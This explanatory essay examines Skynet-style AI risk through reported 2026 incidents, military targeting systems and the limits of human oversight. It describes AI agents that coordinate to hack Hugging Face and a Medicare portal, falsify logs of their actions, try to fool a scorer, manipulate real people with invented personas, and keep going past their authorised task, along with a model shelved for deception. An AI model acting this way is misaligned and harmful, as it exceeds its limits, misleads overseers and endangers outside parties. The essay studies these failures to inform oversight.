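In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a collection of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent must break into software with a known weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

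Many of the agents involved were unintentionally given impossible exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. Of the exercises the agents discussed with each other, 93 percent were among those 198.

Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave messages for others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in roughly five days. About 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

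The agents were only trying to score well on a set of exercises. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any exercise. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. (Verbs like "concluded" refer here to reasoning that the agents wrote down before acting.) So they set out to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have handed in their flags at the start, and the attack gained them nothing.

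The agents organised themselves. One acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Others joined experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. One agent noted that work for the "swarm" had replaced its original exercise. The agents also looked into falsifying the records of their own actions, which they expected the scorer to read. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

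The organisation was messy, though. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some read the board and refused to take part, and one described what it saw as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its assignment, but carried on after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

OpenAI's staff were slow to discover what had happened. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier message board, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't grasp what this meant. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, an alarm at OpenAI went off over suspicious activity inside its network, and the next day staff connected this activity to the break-in. They told Hugging Face, and OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. OpenAI says that a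 monitoring system it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on these tests.

WTOP reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his colleagues to remember this as the first true AI safety incident.

There are reasons for caution about the details. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, although METR says the report notes any important omission. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

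The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do, and most of the activity came from an internal model that the company never intended to release. In a later test, the standard ChatGPT set-up made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely.

That is more encouraging about the products than about the training. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed beyond the limits of the task and communicated with each other without authorisation. The probing was sometimes rewarded, and training strengthens whatever is rewarded, so $c$ can end up too small even if no engineer is as careless as LeCun imagined.

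### Nineteen actions in a British test

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the count overstates the number of independent incidents.

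In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of its alarm and found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the safety filters, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Faulty instructions also made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents misbehaved in some runs that they could have solved properly, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

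### Cheating on a test and defeating humanity

Nobody investigating these incidents reported that the agents planned to harm people in general or to hold power after the test. The agents were trying to pass the test. In Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier again calls such conduct "genie behavior". The term fits an agent that does what it was asked to do, but in a way the person asking would have forbidden.

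The agents that attacked Hugging Face were certainly doing something OpenAI did not want, and some wrote that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway. It is harder to say whether they would have continued over OpenAI's objections, as a Skynet would, because the people who would have objected did not know about the attack. OpenAI's repairs in early July had wiped the agents' earlier message board, and agents soon built another, but rebuilding after a repair does not show that they would have disobeyed an order to stop.

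GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the argument for both sides. Some of its agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, yet when Biyani and colleagues gave it verified orders to stop, it failed to stop in at most 0.3 percent of tests on any set of tasks. Obeying an order to stop and staying within limits unprompted seem to be separate abilities, so a developer who tests only the first could easily miss a problem with the second.

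The agents' motives matter because they determine what would help. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task has no reason to act against its operators once the task is done. Developers can give it tasks that are possible, let it report when one isn't, and state clearly that shutdown takes priority over finishing. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and expanded its existing efforts to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. A system set on defeating people would recognise such measures and behave well in every test until misbehaving could succeed, so good test results would be little evidence that it was safe.

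Still, cheating to finish a task is what Omohundro predicted. The chess robot in his example breaks into other computers to win at chess. The incidents therefore support the modest version of the argument, in which a system overrides its operators' wishes when they interfere with its task. They give almost no support to the version in which the system's goal is to harm humanity. But the modest version would be enough for a Skynet-style outcome if the system also had enough force and people couldn't stop it.

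Clear instructions help only with situations that somebody has thought of. The British institute had not told its agents to avoid manipulating real people, because such a rule had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found wording that worked for one well-understood conflict between two orders, but an agent controlling a thousand vehicles would face conflicts that nobody had written down.

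Small failure rates also matter when there are many agents. If one agent in a thousand ignored a clear order to stop, a test with 1,000 runs would miss the problem more than a third of the time. Among 50,000 agents, about 50 would ignore the order. Even one could be enough to cause harm, since the July attack grew from one agent's request for help.

One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The July 2026 agents were clumsy, left a huge written record and misunderstood the test they were trying to beat, but more capable agents with the same habits would leave less evidence.

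Whether the task ever ends also matters. A coding agent's conflict with its operators ends once its program works, but an agent that has to keep a fleet moving or a military base secure never finishes, so an order to stand down would always interfere with its job.

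## Giving machines decisions over the use of force

In *Terminator 2*, the American government gives Skynet control of its missiles, so Skynet does not have to seize them. A real system could take control of weapons without permission, as OpenAI's agents broke into computers that nobody had given them, but being given control would be much easier. Armed forces have already begun to let machines make parts of the decision to attack, though people have mostly kept the larger decisions, such as whom to fight and when to stop.

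### One drone strike told three ways

Military writers distinguish between a human *in*, *on* and *out of the loop*. The loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking. Suppose a drone is watching a road for ammunition trucks, and its recognition software finds one.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends a picture to its operator and waits. It attacks only after she looks at the truck, checks the map and presses a button.

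With a human on the loop, the drone sends the same picture and a notice that it will attack in 15 seconds. The operator can forbid the attack, but it goes ahead if she is busy with another drone.

With a human out of the loop, the operator launches the drone with orders to attack any ammunition truck on a certain stretch of road. An hour later, the drone finds one and destroys it, and she learns about this afterwards.

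Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The drone meets that definition whenever it can attack without the operator's approval, even if she is watching. Most importantly, a drone that needs her approval won't attack the truck if she does nothing, whereas one she can only veto could destroy it because she wasn't paying attention.

These labels don't show how much the operator actually decides. An operator in the loop who sees a blurred picture and the word "truck" may approve whatever the software suggests, while one out of the loop has still chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. Landmines kill without anyone deciding to attack at that moment, and armies used them long before they had computers. A machine that carries out a single attack without human approval therefore has far less control than one that commands a war.

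### The NSA's SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had a programme called SKYNET that searched phone records for people who might be carrying messages for al-Qaeda. It is the closest documented case of phones and recognition software being used together to support a military campaign.

Slides dated 5 June 2012, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe how the NSA tested the programme. Analysts started with seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and tried to find phones with similar behaviour among about 55 million identifiers seen in Pakistan. They used metadata, which records when and where someone uses a phone and whom they contact, but not what they say. Another set of slides from The Intercept lists behaviour that the programme looked for, such as taking only incoming calls, often changing SIM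 cards and frequently switching the phone off. The programme also compared people's travel.

The most successful method was a random forest, a standard technique combining many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone, such as whether it has connected to more than a certain number of cell towers. The more trees that classify the phone as a courier's, the higher the phone's score.

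To test the method, the analysts left one courier's phone out of the training data, trained the program to tell the other six from ordinary phones, and checked how highly the omitted phone scored. They did this for each of the seven, using 100,000 randomly chosen phones for comparison. When they set the threshold low enough to flag half the couriers' phones, the program also flagged 0.18 percent of the ordinary phones.

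That sounds like a small error, but Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* works out what it would mean for the full search:

$$55{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0018 = 99{,}000$$

So the program would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones. The number of innocent people flagged would be somewhat smaller if some had several phones or SIM cards.

The NSA also reported a much lower false alarm rate of 0.008 percent, or about 4,400 of 55 million phones. It got this rate by searching its own intelligence reports for the word "courier" to find more training examples. Some press accounts gave a figure of 15,000, which comes from multiplying the rate by Pakistan's whole population of about 192 million, but the program scored phones, and many Pakistanis were not in the data. The lower rate is also based on only eight false alarms in a sample of 100,000 phones, so the true number among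 the 55 million could easily be anywhere from 1,900 to 8,700.

Even the better version would mostly flag the wrong people, because couriers are so rare. Let $c$ be the number of couriers' phones, $N$ the number of phones searched and $f$ the false alarm rate. If the program finds half of the couriers, the share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers is approximately

$$\frac{0.5c}{0.5c + fN}$$

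Nobody outside the NSA knows $c$, the number of couriers. If it were 1,000, the program would find 500 of them. At the higher false-positive rate, it would also flag 99,000 other phones, so only one flagged phone in 200 would belong to a courier. At the lower rate, about one in ten would.

The analysts could look at only the phones with the highest scores instead of acting on every flag. Of the top 500, the NSA already had 21 under surveillance, while a random 500 would have included fewer than one. This suggests that the ranking picked up something real, but it may partly have reflected the NSA's earlier suspicions, since the extra training examples came from the agency's own reports.

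Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that there were too few known terrorists to train and test such a program properly, as Popular Science reported. He was especially scathing about the possibility that the NSA had used the same records for both. According to a copy of the slides at the American Civil Liberties Union, the analysts left each courier's phone out of the training when they tested the program on it, so that criticism would apply only to the ordinary phones. But with only seven couriers to test on, a program that finds half of them might find a fifth of all couriers, or four fifths.

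The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his work required him to travel to meet militants. The program was searching for people who moved like couriers, and it had found one, but the NSA labelled him a member of al-Qaeda on its slide, which he denied.

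Whether SKYNET contributed to anyone's death is unknown. The Ars Technica article, which survives in copies such as Gorilla Radio Blog's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), suggested a link to American drone strikes in Pakistan. Popular Science pointed out that nobody outside the agency knew what the NSA did with the results. The slides describe the results as preliminary, and an agency looking for al-Qaeda's leaders has a good reason to follow a courier instead of killing him. But Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark makes it plausible that phone records of this kind contributed to strikes, but doesn't show that SKYNET's scores did.

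### Lavender

In Gaza, the connection between phone data and killing is much more direct, although the Israeli military disputes how it works. In *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that the software of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

According to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from sources such as photos, phone records and social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that officers set the score above which a person could become a target. The organisation believes the underlying method resembles SKYNET's because both start from a small group of suspects and search a whole population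 for people like them.

The officers told Abraham that the army treated Lavender's results "as if it were a human decision". One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although the officers knew that around 10 percent of the results were errors. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the whole list in about five working weeks.

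Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", used phone locations to alert operators when a marked person had entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool that does this, but could not confirm further technical details. It warns that a phone's location doesn't reliably show where its owner is, partly because people in a war change phones. Yet a book by the head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit suggests that repeatedly changing phones could raise a person's suspicion score.

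The IDF, Israel's military, denied in a statement to the Guardian that it uses AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that an entry in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for choosing a target. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently and another officer must approve the result. A commander then assesses the expected harm to civilians in that case before deciding whether to strike, according to the same account. But the officers in +972's investigation said the army had decided in advance that killing up to 15 or 20 civilians was acceptable for each junior militant.

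All the officers are anonymous, and Meyer notes that his magazine, *Fortune*, could not verify their accounts. But the military's denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation cited by Human Rights Watch. In it, an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation doesn't show how carefully officers checked the tool's results after the war began. The written rules may well require what the military says they require, but officers with thousands of names to get through may have ignored them.

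In both accounts, people chose to use Lavender, set its threshold and approved the strikes, so the machine did not escape control. If the officers are right, though, the army gave much of the decision to software while formally keeping a person involved at every stage. This shift required no announcement, so a promise that a person will approve each attack is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

### Weapons that finish an attack alone

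Lavender helps choose targets but leaves the attack to people, while drones in Ukraine have been automating the attack itself. *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, a 2024 opinion article by Tamlyn Hunt in Scientific American, claimed that an increasing number of the war's drones were autonomous, but "autonomous" can describe very different machines.

Many of them are small explosive drones that an operator flies by watching their video. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres of the flight, so some drones carry a small computer that can follow an object in the video. The operator marks a vehicle while the link still works, and the computer steers the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that letting drones steer themselves raised their success rate from 10–20 percent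 to around 70–80 percent. Such a large gain gives an army under attack little reason to wait for better safeguards.

A person still selects the target of such a drone, but can't call off the attack once the link is lost. The next step is for the drone to search an area and choose a target itself, which requires much better recognition. Both sides also fly drones that unwind a thin optical cable behind them. The cable carries video and commands without radio, so the operator stays in control despite jamming, which means jamming doesn't make that next step inevitable.

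A drone that works without a link is also hard for a Skynet to use, because after launch a hostile AI can't redirect it any more than its operators can call it back. The AI would have to change the drone's software or orders before launch. Ten thousand such drones would each make small decisions alone, and one system would control them only if something they shared, such as a mission planner, had set all their destinations.

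Armed ground robots are less independent, and people mostly drive them by remote control. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots without any Ukrainian infantry taking part. *Time* reported in March 2026 that the American start-up Foundation had sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine. Sending two robots amounts to a trial. The robot models of 2026 handle objects badly, so a humanoid that can fight by itself is probably further away than an autonomous drone.

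American policy allows autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack. On a ship facing twenty missiles at once, it may be enough for a sailor to switch on the defensive guns. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the need is urgent. A weapon must also stop or signal its operator for instructions if it can't finish its attack within the time and area that its commander set. This limit would be valuable against a rogue system if the software enforcing it worked.

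### Anthropic and the Pentagon

SKYNET and Lavender are specialised tools, and neither could plan a campaign. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over military use of Claude, a general-purpose model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". When negotiations failed, he had Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, which barred Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

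The Pentagon was also concerned about reliability. Claude had refused some government requests, including some involving threat assessments and intercepted material describing violence. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will work when he gives a lawful order, which is harder if the supplier has trained its own limits into it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes a blunter post by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who was glad that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

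On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. A month earlier, a judge in California had ruled for Anthropic in a related case under a different law, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly.

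The designation weakens one barrier to giving machines decisions over the use of force. A company that refuses to supply a model for autonomous weapons risks losing all its military business, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor with fewer objections. However, the designation also keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, and a demand for every lawful use doesn't amount to a plan to build an autonomous weapon around Claude. The appeals court did not decide whether a language model should control weapons.

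Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack wrongly, and the Pentagon feared that one would fail to attack when needed. Both dangers are real. Training a model never to refuse would address the Pentagon's worry, but it would also remove a possible safeguard if a criminal or rogue agent gained control of the command channel.

### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of enough force concentrated in one place, and governments treat them differently from drones. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

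These promises are politically important, but no inspector can check the software in another country's command bunker. The American promise also covers the information a president receives, while the agreement with China covers only the decision. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president believed it, a human would still have made the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) therefore recommends independent review and careful records for AI systems near nuclear command, and tests of how people actually work with them.

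In *AI and the Bomb* (2023), James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, describes how a state could give an AI control of its arsenal despite such promises. In his scenario, an enemy can use AI to fake a general's voice, a video of missile launchers leaving their base, or a convincing set of intelligence reports. Leaders in a crisis might stop trusting what they see and doubt that their officers could spot a fake in the few minutes available. If an AI system were better at telling real warnings from false ones, giving it control might seem safer.

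Edouard Harris, who co-founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, acknowledged to Scientific American that this was a possible motive, but he thought governments were less likely to give AI control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. Johnson's scenario also doesn't explain why a state that trusts an AI to detect fakes would let it decide on a launch, when it could leave that decision to people. An enemy that can fool officers may also learn to fool the AI. Hunt mentions another remedy, from former senator Sam Nunn and colleagues, of finding ways to give leaders more time. This would remove much of the reason to delegate.

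It is hard to test what current language models would do with such authority. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear states. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose what to announce and what to do, which could differ. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

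In 95 percent of Payne's 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so testing it in only one kind of game would have given a misleading picture of it.

Twenty-one games is a small sample, and Payne designed the crises to be severe. A model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed, and may treat the exercise as a strategy game that rewards boldness. The models also played only each other, so the results don't show whether human leaders would have done better. The results are a good reason not to let a language model advise a president without careful testing, but they aren't evidence of rebellion, because the models were playing the roles that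 Payne had given them.

### How two obedient systems could start a war

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Both programs followed their owners' instructions, and each round of adjustments raised both prices by roughly 27 percent, until one copy was listed at more than $23 million.

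Automated defences could escalate in the same way. Suppose two neighbouring countries each tell their software to answer any attack with 20 percent more force than it received, in order to deter another. First, one country's surveillance drone loses its link and drifts over the border. The neighbour's system classifies it as an attack and destroys its launch site. The first country's system registers an unprovoked strike and hits back 20 percent harder, and the neighbour's system does the same in turn. If the first strike has size $x_0$, the size after $n$ responses is

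$$x_n = x_0 \times 1.2^n$$

After 10 responses, the strikes are about six times as large as the first, and after 20 they are 38 times as large. If each response takes two minutes, 20 responses take 40 minutes, and the two governments might still be trying to find out whose drone it was.

A more moderate rule might not prevent this. If both systems tried to respond with equal force, but each overestimated the damage it had suffered by 20 percent, the strikes would grow at the same rate. Limiting the size of any automatic response would stop the growth, and so would requiring a person to approve the second strike.

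These remedies are a large part of why such a war would not be a Skynet-style outcome. The two governments could end the exchange by changing their systems' rules, because neither system is pursuing a goal of its own that would give it a reason to evade a limit.

The two dangers can still combine. A misaligned AI agent with no weapons could fake a first attack and rely on automated defences to retaliate, much as Skynet relies on Russia's counterstrike.

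## Whether people could still stop it

Human oversight means that people can see what a system does, forbid an action before it happens and stop the system. It is an attractive answer to the Skynet argument because it works whatever the machine's goal is, as long as people can reliably switch the machine off. In the *Terminator* films, the operators try to shut Skynet down, but they act too late.

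To stop a system, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to act, and get the machines to stop. All four steps have to work, and the harm continues until the last one is done.

### Ten thousand delivery robots

Imagine a company with 10,000 delivery robots in 40 cities. The robots are about the size of a suitcase, drive on pavements, and all run the same model. At noon one day they begin driving into people, and each robot injures someone every two hours on average.

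That comes to 5,000 injuries an hour, so the company would notice within minutes. It would take much longer to notice if only one robot in a thousand misbehaved. Those ten robots would injure about five people an hour in total, but a typical city would see only one case every eight hours, and each would look like an ordinary accident.

The staff then have to work out what is happening, and for the first half hour a faulty update, a stolen password and a problem with the model itself could all look the same. If an update is faulty, they can restore the previous version, but if the model is the problem, that version may have the same fault. If a criminal has stolen a password, they need to lock him out. The robots' reports may also be unreliable, since some of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack falsified records of what they had done.

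Deciding whether to halt the robots may involve several firms, because one company developed the model, another built the robots and a third runs the deliveries. Goemans and colleagues expect that companies in the supply chain will have to work together to manage the risks of a model in a robot body. Their warning about a monoculture would also apply to this fleet. Halting the robots at noon would delay prescriptions as well as lunches, and the engineer who first sees the problem may not have the authority to stop deliveries in 40 cities.

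Finally, someone sends the order to stop, which works on the robots that receive it and obey it. If $N$ robots each cause $r$ injuries an hour, the total is roughly

$$H = N r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

Suppose the steps take 5, 30, 20 and 5 minutes. The response then takes an hour, and the robots injure 5,000 people. Noticing twice as fast would spare about 200 of them. Letting the engineer on duty halt the fleet within a minute and investigate afterwards would cut the whole response to 11 minutes and spare about 4,000. Factories already let workers press the emergency stop on a machine without first finding out what is wrong with it.

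### When the order to stop fails

If the robots ignore the order, people can still stop them by keeping them from recharging. Suppose a full battery lasts four hours and the fleet's charge at noon ranges evenly from empty to full, so the average robot has two hours left. If no robot can recharge, the last will stop at four o'clock, after the fleet has injured about 10,000 people. That would be terrible, but battery life would limit the harm, whereas it would not limit a program that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

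| Physical limit | How it helps people | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Battery life | The robots run down within hours | The attack takes less time than that, or the robots sit parked and save their charge |
| Charging points | People know where the robots have to go and can cut the power there | The hostile system controls the chargers, or a hospital depends on the same supply |
| Network links | A robot whose model runs in the cloud can no longer plan | The robot carries its own model |
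| Spare parts | The fleet shrinks as wheels and motors wear out | The attack ends within days, or suppliers keep delivering |

Cutting the network can also backfire, because the order to stop usually travels over the same link. If a robot carries its own model, cutting it off leaves nobody able to recall it. Designers can avoid this by making the robot halt whenever it loses contact. Perlo and colleagues note that British rules already require drones to be able to return safely to the ground if communication fails. An army is unlikely to accept such a rule, since an enemy could then disarm its drones by jamming them.

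All four limits work slowly, so they would wear down a fleet of delivery robots that fought for a week but would not stop a drone that reaches its target in ten minutes.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did stop several times in 2026, which is the best recent evidence for the argument from oversight. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The Hugging Face attack was one reason. Another, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

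Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tighter security caused significant costs and delays to its research. The slowdown also came at a bad time for its business. Liu (刘, 2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a single quarter. Investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. Anthropic also halted some of its own tests and training that summer.

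On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. An alarm alerted the company after 15 minutes, but staff then took about two and a half hours, ten times as long, to stop the training run.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them for work that involved tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before training resumed on 1 October.

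In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint, part of the difficulty was that OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

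These successes count against the claim that companies will never slow down. But stopping was unusually easy, because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers, no customer depended on the training runs, and OpenAI didn't have to recall a model it hadn't released. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, once it has looked for the cause of the problems and trained for better behaviour.

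Outsiders also had to take a lot on trust. Liu reports that people online asked how anyone outside the company could check the August repairs, and some suspected that a "safety pause" could be a cover for a disappointing training run. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

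### The Medicare portal

When OpenAI was pausing its training in August, it had only just discovered a break-in that one of its agents had carried out in June. The agent was researching medical spending in Australia and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

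Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review that covered billions of past test and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
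- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff saw it.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it, and the Australians took nearly six more to act, for a total of up to 88 days. The agent had needed only part of one morning, so the break-in was over before anyone could decide whether to stop it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company reported the breach, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

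The break-in was minor, which partly explains the lack of hurry. Services Australia classed its impact as low, and robots that injured people would attract attention much sooner. OpenAI also became far better at noticing. In September its alarm took 15 minutes to go off, though that was during a training run on its own systems. The Australian government's systems did not detect the June break-in. The Straits Times reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the Medicare portal was not an isolated case.

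Attackers of every kind are getting faster. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between someone detecting a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, describes a fall from days to hours. The earlier figures differ widely, and the sources may be measuring different things, but both put the present figure in hours. A warning that goes unread for 36 hours would come too late to stop an attack that takes 10 hours.

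Large groups of agents are even harder to follow. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents posted a message or file about every six seconds. Nobody could have read them all as they appeared, let alone worked out which messages mattered.

### Why supervisors miss errors

A person watching at the right moment can still miss the mistake because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

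Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

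The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from about 82 percent to about 46 percent, so experience made the drop much smaller but didn't eliminate it.

These radiologists were trained, had the evidence on the screen and looked at one image at a time. No patient's treatment depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful than usual, and in many countries a second radiologist reads every screening mammogram. But nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than a supervisor has when a machine errs once a month.

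Scale makes this worse. If 100 people supervised the 10,000 delivery robots, and each robot made one decision a minute worth checking, a supervisor would have 0.6 seconds for each decision. The Israeli officers who described Lavender reportedly spent more than 30 times as long on each name. A real company would use software to pick out the few decisions worth reviewing, but its staff would then depend on that software to detect the robots' errors, and they would be prone to automation bias there too.

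### A working switch that nobody uses

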